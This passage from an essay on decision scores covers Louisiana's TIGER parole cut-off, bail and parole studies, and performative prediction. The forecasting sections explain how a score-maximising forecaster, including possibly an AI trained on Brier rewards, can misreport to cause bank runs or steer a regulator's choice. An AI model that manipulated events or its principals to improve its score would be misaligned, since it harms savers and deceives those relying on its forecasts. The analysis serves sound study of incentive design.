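| Cost of detention | $3.0 million | $4.8 million |
| Net result of holding all 300 | $0.6 million gain | $1.2 million loss |
| Decision | Detain | Release |

Releasing them would still lead to 90 more offences, and the victims would not be the households that get a father or a son back. Detaining them would keep 210 people in prison who would not have offended. Every cut-off involves a trade-off like this. Among prisoners with a risk of exactly 0.25, the board holds three who would not offend for each one who would. At 0.40, it holds one and a half.

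Real costs of detention can be higher. Verite News reports that Louisiana pays about $37,000 a year for each prisoner and about $2,200 for each person on parole supervision. If C is the difference, $34,800, detaining someone with a 25% risk would be worthwhile only if the offence did more than $139,200 of harm, even without counting the costs to his household. Releasing one person probably saves less than $34,800, because the prison still has to pay its guards and heat its buildings.

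The formula works only if p, H and C refer to the same period and the same kind of event. PATTERN's label covers three years. If a prisoner has a 40% chance of rearrest over three years, spread evenly, his chance in any one year is about 16%. If the cost of one year's detention gives a cut-off of 0.25, a board that used the 40% figure would detain him when it should release him. His risk in the first year may be higher than 16%, because people tend to reoffend soon after release, so the board needs a one-year forecast.

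H also varies. A prisoner with a 50% chance of committing a theft that would do $4,000 of harm has an expected harm of $2,000. Another with a 10% chance of committing an assault that would do $200,000 of harm has an expected harm of $20,000. The first is more likely to reoffend, but the second has ten times the expected harm. Separate scores for violent and non-violent crime help capture this difference. PATTERN has a separate violence score but then gives each prisoner the higher of his two risk levels, which discards some of the information.

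Finally, a year in prison may change what someone does after he leaves. If it raises his later chance of committing a similar offence by d, this adds dH to C, and the cut-off becomes C/H + d. With the household included, a 5-point rise in later risk would move the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.45, and a 5-point fall would move it to 0.35. Louisiana's figures don't show whether prison raises or lowers later risk. Five years after release, 40.3% of people who had served their full sentences had returned to crime, compared with 22.2% of those released on parole. Critics of the 2024 law use these figures against it, but parole boards try to choose the safer prisoners, so the gap would exist even if parole had no effect.

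Louisiana's rule omits this calculation. Its cut-off is the edge of the low-risk band in a tool designed to allocate classes and counselling. A cut-off that makes sense for offering someone a class, which costs little and may help him, is very unlikely to make sense for refusing him a hearing.

### Omitted-payoff bias

The gap between the score's target and the board's job also distorts comparisons between the score and the board. Suppose prisoner A has a 30% risk of reoffending and supports a household that would lose $6,000 if he stayed in prison. Prisoner B has a 28% risk and lives alone. The board is right to release A, because holding him would cost $16,000 and prevent $12,000 of expected harm. It is also right to hold B, because holding him costs $10,000 and prevents $11,200. An analyst who looks only at reoffending will conclude that the board made a mistake, because it released the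 riskier man.

This error, called omitted-payoff bias, arises when an analyst judges a decision by one outcome although the person who made it was legitimately pursuing several. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as the first difficulty in comparing algorithms with judges, because an analyst cannot observe a judge's prediction directly, only the decision, which in sentencing also reflects retribution and deterrence.

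A parole decision includes at least four things that a reoffending score omits, one of which is punishment. Landry argues that early release insults victims, and some people would hold a murderer for his full term even if it were certain that he would never kill again. But judges have usually assumed the possibility of parole when they set sentences, so removing it later may make the punishment longer than they intended. Several legal scholars told ProPublica that this may breach the constitutional ban on increasing sentences retroactively.

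The prisoner's loss of liberty is another cost. If the board values a year of his freedom at $15,000, the cost of holding him nearly doubles, from $16,000 to $31,000, and the cut-off rises from 0.40 to 0.775. Whether to include this cost is a question about the purpose of punishment, which data on reoffending cannot settle. Someone who thinks the loss of liberty is the whole point of a sentence would leave it out, while someone who thinks a prisoner has served enough by the time he becomes eligible for parole would include it.

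Rehabilitation and the interests of families also count, and a family can have reasons both for and against release. Jessie Soileau, who has one leg and several health problems, asked the Louisiana board in August 2025 to free her son Ray because she needed his help. He was in prison for punching her in the eye and then fighting the police. Four of the five board members voted to release him. The fifth thought he was a danger to his family, and her vote alone was enough to keep him in prison. He must wait five years to apply again. His mother would have suffered much of the harm from either wrongly releasing him or wrongly keeping him in prison, and the board could not have weighed those harms using a score of his criminal history.

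### Children and conduct in prison

The evidence is mixed on whether children are worse off when a parent goes to prison. Courts often assign cases to judges at random, and the best studies make use of this. Some judges imprison more people than others, so similar parents receive different sentences by chance, and researchers can compare their children.

*The Intergenerational Effects of Parental Incarceration* (Dobbie and colleagues, 2018) used this method in Sweden and found that a parent's imprisonment increased teenage crime and pregnancy and reduced employment in early adulthood, mostly among children from the poorest families. *The Effects of Parental and Sibling Incarceration* (Norris, Pecenco and Weaver, 2021), however, found that in Ohio a parent's imprisonment made children 4.9 percentage points less likely to go to prison themselves. Its estimates for school performance were too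 imprecise to show a modest effect in either direction. Imprisonment may have removed some parents who were violent or drew their children into crime, and seeing a parent imprisoned may also have deterred children.

These studies compare prison with no prison for convicted parents. A parent considered for parole has already been away for years, and the child may have adjusted or grown up, so one more year could have quite a different effect. The household's $6,000 cost is also an average. Some households bear much higher costs, and others are better off with the prisoner away. If a prisoner's absence were worth $4,000 to his family, the total cost of holding him would fall to $6,000 and the cut-off to 0.15.

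A board could estimate the household cost for each prisoner, but with the figures above, a childless man with a 30% risk would then stay in prison while a father with the same record and risk went home. An operator who finds that unfair can apply the average household cost to everyone. If half of prisoners have households that would lose $6,000, the average is $3,000 and the cut-off for all of them is 13,000/40,000 = 0.325. This treats prisoners alike but gets some families' costs wrong.

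In *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (2013), the economist Ilyana Kuziemko studied a reform in Georgia that removed discretionary parole for certain offenders. These offenders broke more prison rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and reoffended at higher rates after release than prisoners the reform did not affect. The prospect of parole had given them a reason to behave and to prepare for life outside. Kuziemko also found that longer prison terms reduced reoffending and that Georgia's parole board did well at keeping riskier prisoners in for longer. Her results support giving parole boards discretion, but they don't suggest that early release is always better.

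The Prison Policy Initiative's *An Act of Regression* (2024) makes the same argument about Louisiana, that ending parole removes a major reason to join programmes and avoid fights. The group campaigns against mass imprisonment and offers no measurement of the law's effects. Alexander, writing through a fellow prisoner, told ProPublica that people who had lost hope of reducing their time had turned to drugs and violence. This is only one man's account, but it is what Kuziemko's findings would predict.

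TIGER's fixed inputs cause this problem only for some prisoners. A man with a low rating still has a reason to meet the other four conditions, but a man with a moderate rating does not, because nothing he does will get him a hearing. The tool's designers wanted the most rehabilitation for prisoners with moderate ratings.

Giving points for good conduct also has a weakness. If finishing a course lowers a prisoner's score, some will enrol only to lower it, and completion will become a poorer sign of who has changed. Kerr's warning about rewards applies here, since the prisoner is rewarded for attendance when the aim is reform. An operator can limit the damage by re-estimating the points as behaviour changes. Removing them would bring back the problem that Kuziemko found.

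### The New York bail study

The most influential claim that algorithms outperform judges comes from a pretrial study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and compared its release decisions with the judges'.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail largely because it limits omitted-payoff bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe New York law as narrower still, covering only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Under either account, judges were not supposed to consider punishment or rehabilitation. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that their results held even if judges had been giving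 weight to defendants' jobs or marriages.

A second problem, called selective labels, is that researchers see outcomes only for defendants whom judges release. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with it by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. In an invented example, a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, of whom 12 miss their court dates, and a lenient judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 20 do. If the court assigned cases at random, the two groups of defendants were alike, so the lenient judge's 20 extra releases account for the 8 extra failures. That 40% failure rate gives researchers some evidence about people whom the strict judge would have jailed. Nobody has outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about them.

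In simulations, the model could reduce crime (mainly failure to appear) by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The gains came partly from the riskiest defendants. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%, and stricter judges did not concentrate their extra detentions on the highest-risk people. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and jail low-risk people who faced a serious one.

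These gains are simulated, and later work makes them less certain. Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with an algorithm was an improvement in the cases where they made such errors, but whether it was an improvement in every case depended on how bad one considered each kind of mistake.

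Parole boards have a much wider job than New York's bail judges, so the same comparison would be harder to trust. The method for selective labels might still work, because Louisiana assigns board members to cases at random and their approval rates differ widely. Two members voted for parole in only about 21% of cases, while the chair voted for it nearly twice as often. Researchers could use those differences to learn about prisoners whom stricter panels refuse.

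But since the 2024 rule, no panel has been able to parole anyone with a moderate or high TIGER rating, so the state can no longer check directly whether excluding these prisoners was right. It will still observe them when their sentences end, but by then they will be older and will not have parole supervision. Patrol data have the same defect for streets that officers never visit.

### What happened when officials used scores

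The main evidence from an actual parole board is Richard Berk's 2017 study in Pennsylvania, *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions and recidivism*. The board began receiving machine-learning forecasts that separated prisoners likely to be rearrested for violence from those likely to be rearrested for other crimes. Berk compared cases with forecasts to similar cases without them. The overall release rate did not change, but the mix of people released did, and rearrests for both violent and non-violent crimes appeared to fall.

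The result is encouraging because the board released as many people as before and seems to have chosen them better. The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial, and Berk had helped to develop the forecasts. The study also measured the benefit in rearrests, the outcome the forecasts targeted. We cannot tell from the study whether the families of the newly refused prisoners lost more than the families of the newly released ones gained.

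Jung and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Philadelphia of another tool by Berk's group, which staff used to decide how closely to supervise people who were already out. Using the tool reduced the burden of supervision without significantly increasing reoffending. Choosing whom to supervise less closely is a good use for an imperfect score, because a mistake does less harm than a year in prison and officers can correct it within weeks.

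The first randomised field trial that gave judges a modern risk score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and concerned pretrial release. A clerk numbered the cases in sequence, and the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only in even-numbered cases. The PSA scores the risk of failure to appear, new crime and new violent crime, and includes a recommendation. Imai and colleagues analysed the first 1,891 cases, and the percentages below are calculated from their counts.

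| | Judge without the scores | Judge with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released without having to pay cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Failed to appear in court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The scores had very little effect. There were hints that they made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but they had no clear effect on racial differences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that later analyses also found no significant effect on errors, although judges followed the recommendations about 70% of the time.

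Imai and colleagues also concluded that the PSA's advice may be too severe unless a county considers a missed court date or a new crime harmful enough. In the cut-off formula, the advice fits a large H or a small C. They add that the judges' own decisions may also have been too severe. A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that the PSA on its own would have wrongly flagged more people than the judges did. This is hard to reconcile with any general claim that scores beat judges.

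Studies of sentencing also find small effects. In Virginia, judges often overrode a score meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison, and the score's influence declined over time. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

None of this is good evidence about Louisiana, where the score decides who gets a hearing. The PSA in Dane County and Berk's forecasts in Pennsylvania had modest effects, but the judges and the parole board were free to ignore them.

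### What judges and boards leave out

The best defence of scores is that people leave out costs too, and do it out of sight. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied over 22,000 pretrial bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Simple rules with a few conditions could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions, but the rules differed between magistrates. On similar cases, a magistrate's rulings matched each other 76% of the time but matched a colleague's only about 55% of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A young defendant's freedom could therefore depend on the unwritten cut-off of whichever magistrate was on duty.

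Judges may also use less information than they say. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment on bail in which a rule with only two factors best described 75.5% of participants' decisions. In Louisiana, one defence lawyer told Verite News anonymously that the new board cares only about the crime and the victim's opposition, and no longer about degrees, Bible study or repaired relationships with children. If that is right, the board's unaided judgement omits rehabilitation as completely as TIGER does.

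Board members have a personal reason to leave out the costs of detention. Leah Wang of the Prison Policy Initiative attributes part of a fall in parole across more than two dozen states to boards' fear of a public backlash if someone they release commits a violent crime. A member who refuses parole faces no such backlash, since the harm falls on the prisoner and his family. In effect, H includes the member's own reputation and C includes almost nothing. A written cut-off at least lets people debate these values, and a legislature can change it far more easily than the instincts of seven board members.

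That advantage exists only if someone writes the values down. Alexander said that prisoners had "no idea" how officials calculated their TIGER scores, and Louisiana's corrections department did not answer ProPublica's questions about the tool. When a cut-off is secret or unexplained, its omissions are at least as hard to see as a parole board's, and they apply to everyone.

People also catch some things that scores miss. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues examined a sample of decisions that no simple rule could explain. Errors in the records, charges in other counties, or case details missing from the data explained all of them. At Allen's hearing in 2021, a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong about him, and the prison warden described how hard Allen had worked. Three former members of Louisiana's board told ProPublica that they did not object to TIGER as one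 factor among many. Using it that way would keep its consistency for ordinary cases and let the board hear evidence in unusual ones. If members also had to record their reasons for departing from the score, the state could later check whether they had been right.

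## Scoring forecasts that can change events

Publishing a forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. The parole calculations did not account for this, because they treated a score as only an estimate of a prisoner's chance of reoffending. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, savers may withdraw their money, and the bank will fail if it loses enough deposits at once. A forecaster whose only goal is a good prediction score has no reason to consider the harm to savers.

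### Why honesty pays when nobody reacts

Most forecasting contests and researchers use some version of the Brier score. A forecaster gives a probability p that an event will happen, and the outcome o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The loss on each question is (o − p)², and the Brier score is the average loss, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out.

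If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), measures how uncertain the event is. The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when she reports the true probability. If q is 0.3, reporting 30% gives an expected loss of 0.21, while reporting 10% or 50% gives 0.25.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probability. Some rules that look reasonable are not proper, such as one where the loss is the distance between the forecast p and the outcome o. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance has an expected loss of 0.42 if they report 30% and 0.30 if they report 0%, so forecasters would do best by rounding every answer to 0% or 100%. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is proper.

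These proofs hold q fixed while p varies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states it explicitly. The assumption is safe for forecasts of tomorrow's rain, but much less so for forecasts about a bank, because they can affect what happens to it.

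### A bank run at 30% or 95%

Suppose a newspaper forecasts the chance of a run on a local bank. If it prints 30%, a few savers withdraw their money and the chance of a run is 30%. If it prints 95%, queues form outside the branches and the chance is 95%. Both forecasts are self-confirming, meaning each is correct once people have read it.

An honest forecast of probability q has an expected loss of q(1 − q), which is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for a forecast of 30% and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for a forecast of 95%. A forecaster who wants the best score will therefore publish 95%. If a run would cost savers £20 million, publishing 95% instead of 30% raises their expected loss from £6 million to £19 million. The forecaster pays none of that and improves her expected score by 0.1625.

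Checking her record would not expose the problem. If she did the same to 100 banks, about 95 would suffer runs, just as she forecast. Calibration tests compare stated probabilities with how often events happen. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can pass demanding tests of this kind and still have the highest possible expected loss once its influence on events is counted.

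The Brier score rewards certainty, whether the likely outcome is a bank run or a safe bank, because the expected loss q(1 − q) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If the two self-confirming forecasts were 5% and 70%, their expected losses would be 0.0475 and 0.21. The forecaster would then do best by keeping the bank safe, which would also serve the savers, but only by luck.

### Retraining on a world the model has changed

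*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its current name in machine learning. The paper studies models that support decisions and so influence what they predict, as crime forecasts do when they direct patrols. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later research, gives the example of borrowers who change their finances to suit a credit model until the model no longer works.

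The usual response is to retrain the model on new data. Repeated retraining can converge to what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable point, where the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. They give conditions under which retraining reaches such a point and the model's prediction loss there is close to the lowest possible. Broadly, people must not react too strongly to small changes in the model.

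A bank example shows what can happen otherwise. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, suppose that a forecast of p makes the chance of a run

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This has self-confirming forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper first forecasts a 50% chance of a run, the actual chance is 47.6%. It prints 47.6% next time, the chance falls again, and the forecasts eventually settle at 10%. If it starts at 70%, the actual chance is 71.8%, and the forecasts climb to 90%. Retraining leads to an accurate forecast either way, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee of low loss concerns prediction error, so it doesn't protect savers.

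### How far a score-maximiser strays

A forecaster who understands her influence can do better than any self-confirming forecast. The table applies the Brier score to the same formula.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

She minimizes her expected loss by announcing that a run is certain, although the 90% forecast would have been honest. The announcement is false because the bank still has a 5.4% chance of escaping a run.

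The exaggeration is easier to calculate when influence follows a straight line. Let α be the share of any change in the forecast that carries over to the event, so that with α = 0.2, raising the forecast by 10 points raises the chance of a run by 2. When α is below 0.5 and the best report lies between 0% and 100%, that report satisfies

p − f(p) = α(p − 0.5)

Suppose the only self-confirming forecast is 80% and α is 0.2. The forecaster does best by publishing 90%, which makes the true chance 82%. Her expected loss is 0.154, compared with 0.160 if she had published 80%. The 8-point gap between her forecast and the true chance is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5).

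Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true probability can't exceed α times the distance between the report and 50%, where α is now the greatest sensitivity of the event to the forecast. If α is 0.2, the best-scoring report is therefore off by at most 10 percentage points. They also show that every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which honesty is the only best report when forecasts don't affect events, rewards misreporting in some cases where they do. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. Because these cases were simulated, the result doesn't show how often real forecasters could gain by misreporting.

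They also assume that the forecaster knows exactly how people will react. Real forecasters rarely do, but this protects less than it might seem to, because forecasts can come to influence events without anyone planning it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists selection as one way this can happen. If a newspaper employs several forecasters and keeps the ones with the best scores, those who happen to make self-confirming predictions of disaster may outlast the rest.

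Changing the scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make misreporting as small as the operator likes, if the operator knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. These rules penalize some errors far more than others. To hold the misreport to about 0.7 points when α could be 0.5, their rule penalizes an error near 67% about 360 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. Under this rule, the forecaster also prefers either the highest or the lowest self-confirming forecast, so she could choose the bank run while reporting honestly. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small.

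A safer approach is to stop the forecaster from optimising her influence at all. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods, including retraining, do this by holding the event's probability fixed while they adjust the forecast. The resulting forecast is honest but, as in the drift from 50% or 70%, not necessarily good for savers.

### Charging the forecaster for harm

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a trader may profit by making it happen. In *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for scoring rules that never reward someone for an action that harms the principal, the person who pays for the forecasts.

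A simple way to do this for the bank is to add a penalty of k to the forecaster's loss whenever a run occurs. The penalty doesn't depend on her prediction, so the rule stays proper if she has no influence. With k = 1, her expected loss is 0.51 at the 30% forecast and 0.9975 at the 95% forecast, so she now prefers the safer bank. Any penalty above 0.25 would reverse her preference in this example.

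This requires the operator to know which outcomes are bad and roughly how bad. It can also be expensive, because a forecaster who pays for every run, including those she had nothing to do with, will want a higher fee. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a rule of this kind can in the worst case cost the operator on the order of n times as much as a rule without the protection. A plausible reason is that each forecaster might cause the harm alone, so each needs a full incentive not to.

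Their forecasters make a prediction and then act, which describes traders better than newspapers. When the forecast itself influences people, the charge creates a different distortion. For the bank whose only self-confirming forecast is 80%, with α = 0.2 and k = 1, the forecaster's best report is 73%, although the true chance of a run is 79%. She now gains by falsely reassuring savers rather than by frightening them.

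*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. This assumes that somebody can carry out the audits.

### Forecasting each option separately

Sometimes no single-number forecast can be correct. Suppose officials close schools whenever forecasters put the chance of a flu outbreak above 40%, and closing them cuts the chance from 60% to 10%. If forecasters say 60%, the schools close and the forecast is too high. If they say 10%, the schools stay open and the forecast is too low. Forecasters can instead give a conditional forecast, such as "60% if schools stay open, 10% if they close." This is correct whatever the officials decide, as long as the forecast affects the outbreak only through their decision.

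Conditional forecasts give the forecaster an incentive to steer the decision. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to a regulator trying to save a bank. Plan A would save it with probability 50% and plan B with probability 25%. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the regulator chooses A and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she claims that A has only a 20% chance, the regulator chooses B and her expected loss falls to 0.1875. Her false forecast is never tested because the regulator doesn't carry out A.

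Hudson's remedy is to hire at least two forecasters and score each one against the others. With two forecasters, each one's score is the other's loss minus her own. If both are honest, the expected difference is zero under either plan, so neither gains by getting the regulator to choose the more predictable plan.

Suppose one forecaster still claims 20% for plan A while the other says 50%, and the regulator uses the more favourable forecast for each plan. The regulator chooses A, and the liar's expected loss is 0.34 against her rival's 0.25, so her net score is −0.09. If both tell the same lie, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that this kind of competition works generally, and that no other rule that treats all outcomes alike does. Unlike a charge for harm, the competition doesn't require the operator to put a price on each outcome.

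The remedy requires forecasters to share the same information, an assumption Hudson hopes later work will loosen. The options also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit without saying what he would order, so a prediction that he won't enjoy the food could still push him towards a cheaper dish. Finally, the forecasts must be conditional on a decision. A regulator can ask for a forecast under each plan, but the thousands of savers who read a newspaper each decide separately, so the remedy doesn't obviously help them.

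The experimental evidence comes from a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the simulated decision-maker towards predictable actions. They became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Competitive scoring kept the results improving and reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

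AI forecasters may not yet be good enough at conditional questions to use this approach. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier found AIs significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there expected AIs to improve gradually at conditional questions, and thought they were still behind the best human forecasters.

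### When the most accurate forecast is the less useful one

A score can also leave out costs when the forecast has no effect on the event. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, but of two honest, imperfect forecasts, the one with the better score can still lead to the worse decision.

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, using forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. They imagined an official dividing K units of a resource, such as beds or ventilators, among the states. The official divides them so that, according to the forecast, every state has the same chance of having enough. The allocation score, calculated once the real need is known, is the unmet need that a perfect division of the same K units would have avoided.

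In a small example, a forecast predicts average needs of 1 unit in one place and 4 in another, with a particular spread around each. The official has 10 units to share and sends 2 to the first place and 8 to the second. The real needs turn out to be 1 and 10, so 2 units of need go unmet. Even a perfect division would have left 1 unit unmet, so the allocation score is the difference, 1.

They then scored real forecasts for 3 January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, assuming 15,000 units and a need for one per new admission. The accuracy column uses the mean weighted interval score, a standard measure that penalises wide predicted ranges and ranges that miss the outcome. Lower scores are better in both columns, and ranks are out of ten models.

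| Forecast | Accuracy score | Avoidable unmet need |
|---|---|---|
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 91 (1st) | 995 (3rd) |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 102 (2nd) | 1,358 (8th) |
| CU-select | 133 (4th) | 669 (1st) |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 159 (5th) | 873 (2nd) |
| No forecast: shares by population | – | 865 |

An official who followed JHUAPL-Bucky because it was more accurate than CU-select would have left 689 more patients without a resource they could have had. JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the truth in many states, but they were wrong about the states' relative needs. Allocating by them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan, and too little to Florida and California.

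The two measures ranked the models more similarly over a longer period. Across 13 weeks, the same four models came top on both, in a different order. The COVIDhub ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts, averaged 389 units of avoidable unmet need, compared with 464 for allocating by population. No individual team's model beat the population rule. An official would not have learned this from the accuracy score, because it can't grade an allocation made without a forecast.

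These allocations are hypothetical. The results also depend on the supply of 15,000, since the choice of forecast matters much less when supplies are plentiful or very scarce. Gerding and colleagues count each unmet need equally and assume that the allocation doesn't change how many people fall ill. They therefore exclude vaccines, because allocating them would let forecasts influence the outcomes they predict.

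The allocation score can miss errors in a forecast of total need. In the small example, a forecast of 2 and 8 would have led to the same division as 1 and 4, and so to the same score, although it predicts twice the need. An official deciding how much to buy needs a different rule. If each unit costs £1,000 and each unmet need does £10,000 of harm, the official should buy enough to cover the need with probability 1 − 1,000/10,000 = 90%. The forecast should then be judged at that level, which depends on the ratio of two costs, much as a parole cut-off does.

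### Language models trained on forecasting scores

Researchers now use proper scores to train AI forecasters as well as to grade them. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a language model with 14 billion parameters gave a probability for each question, and its reward was the negative of the Brier loss. Reinforcement learning then made high-reward answers more likely. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that one model of this size matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated.

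*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 5–10% improvement in Brier score from this kind of training. It also warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, probably because the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. These extreme forecasts resemble the exaggeration in the bank example but have a different cause, so they aren't evidence of steering.

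The choice of proper score still matters in training, and so does its implementation. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that different rules can give a model different learning signals when data are limited, even though honesty is optimal under all of them. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that penalizing badly formatted answers doesn't change which forecasts earn the highest reward, but finds that the logarithmic score no longer exactly guarantees honesty when programmers set a minimum probability to avoid infinite penalties.

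*AlphaBet* trains on questions whose answers are already known, and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) lets models replay past events. These forecasts can't affect the outcome, for example by starting a bank run, so the condition for honesty holds during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions and reports better predictions after eight consecutive days. Its forecasts could affect events, but only if someone acted on them.

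Training a model only on past events can't show how it will behave once people act on its forecasts. Hudson suggests that such a model might start to exploit its influence when deployed where it knows it has some. This is a conjecture about how training generalises, and his experiments did not test it on language models.

The question has become more pressing as AI forecasts have improved. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that humans still outperformed AI models, but projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars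 on it.

The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months, so its results are weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written in August by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute provides stronger support, having found AI systems roughly level with top human forecasters on the institute's own set of questions.

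Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News, in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that AI forecasting was "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets because some customers use it when they trade. This is his guess, and the article gives no measurement, but trading on a forecast could change the price it predicts.

### Bettors who try to change the answer

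The best-documented attempt to manipulate a forecasting outcome was by human bettors, who targeted a news report. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had landed near the city of Beit Shemesh. Users of Polymarket, a prediction market, had bet about $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. According to Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*, strangers pressed Fabian to write that the object was a fragment of an Israeli interceptor, which would have helped those who bet "no".

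One man threatened to kill Fabian and listed details about his family and home. Another, who admitted betting that there would be no strike, reportedly offered one of Fabian's colleagues a share of his winnings for getting the report changed. Fabian refused to change it and went to the police. Much of this account is his own, but ReadWrite's *Death threats over Polymarket bet spark scrutiny* reports that Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

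The bettors tried to alter the record that would settle the bet, not to cause or prevent a missile strike, and they harmed a reporter who had no stake in the outcome. Shi and colleagues' theory concerns actions that harm the principal, so a market could satisfy it and still leave journalists exposed unless the principal counts harm to them. The case doesn't show whether an AI trained on a Brier score would behave similarly. The evidence for that is still limited to mathematical results and toy simulations.

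Not offering a question removes the incentive it would create to influence the event, and nobody has to estimate the forecaster's influence or the harm, but it also means there is no forecast. Polymarket withdrew a contract on an explosion during a SpaceX Artemis launch after a public backlash. Senator Chris Murphy called for an end to markets on government action, and he and several colleagues asked the US regulator to crack down on contracts tied to assassinations and deaths.

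## Defining success for a surgical robot

Whoever sets a target for a surgical robot has to decide when to measure success, as well as what to count and for which patients. We can score a forecast once we know whether the event happened, but there is no single point at which the outcome of an operation is settled. A patient can leave the operating theatre in good condition, get an infection a week later, and learn only after several years whether her cancer has come back.

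### Who controls the instruments

Almost a quarter of operations in the United States involve a robot, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), but nearly all of these robots move only as a surgeon directs. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) examined 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023 and sorted them by how much each does on its own.

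| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out a specific task automatically | 4 |
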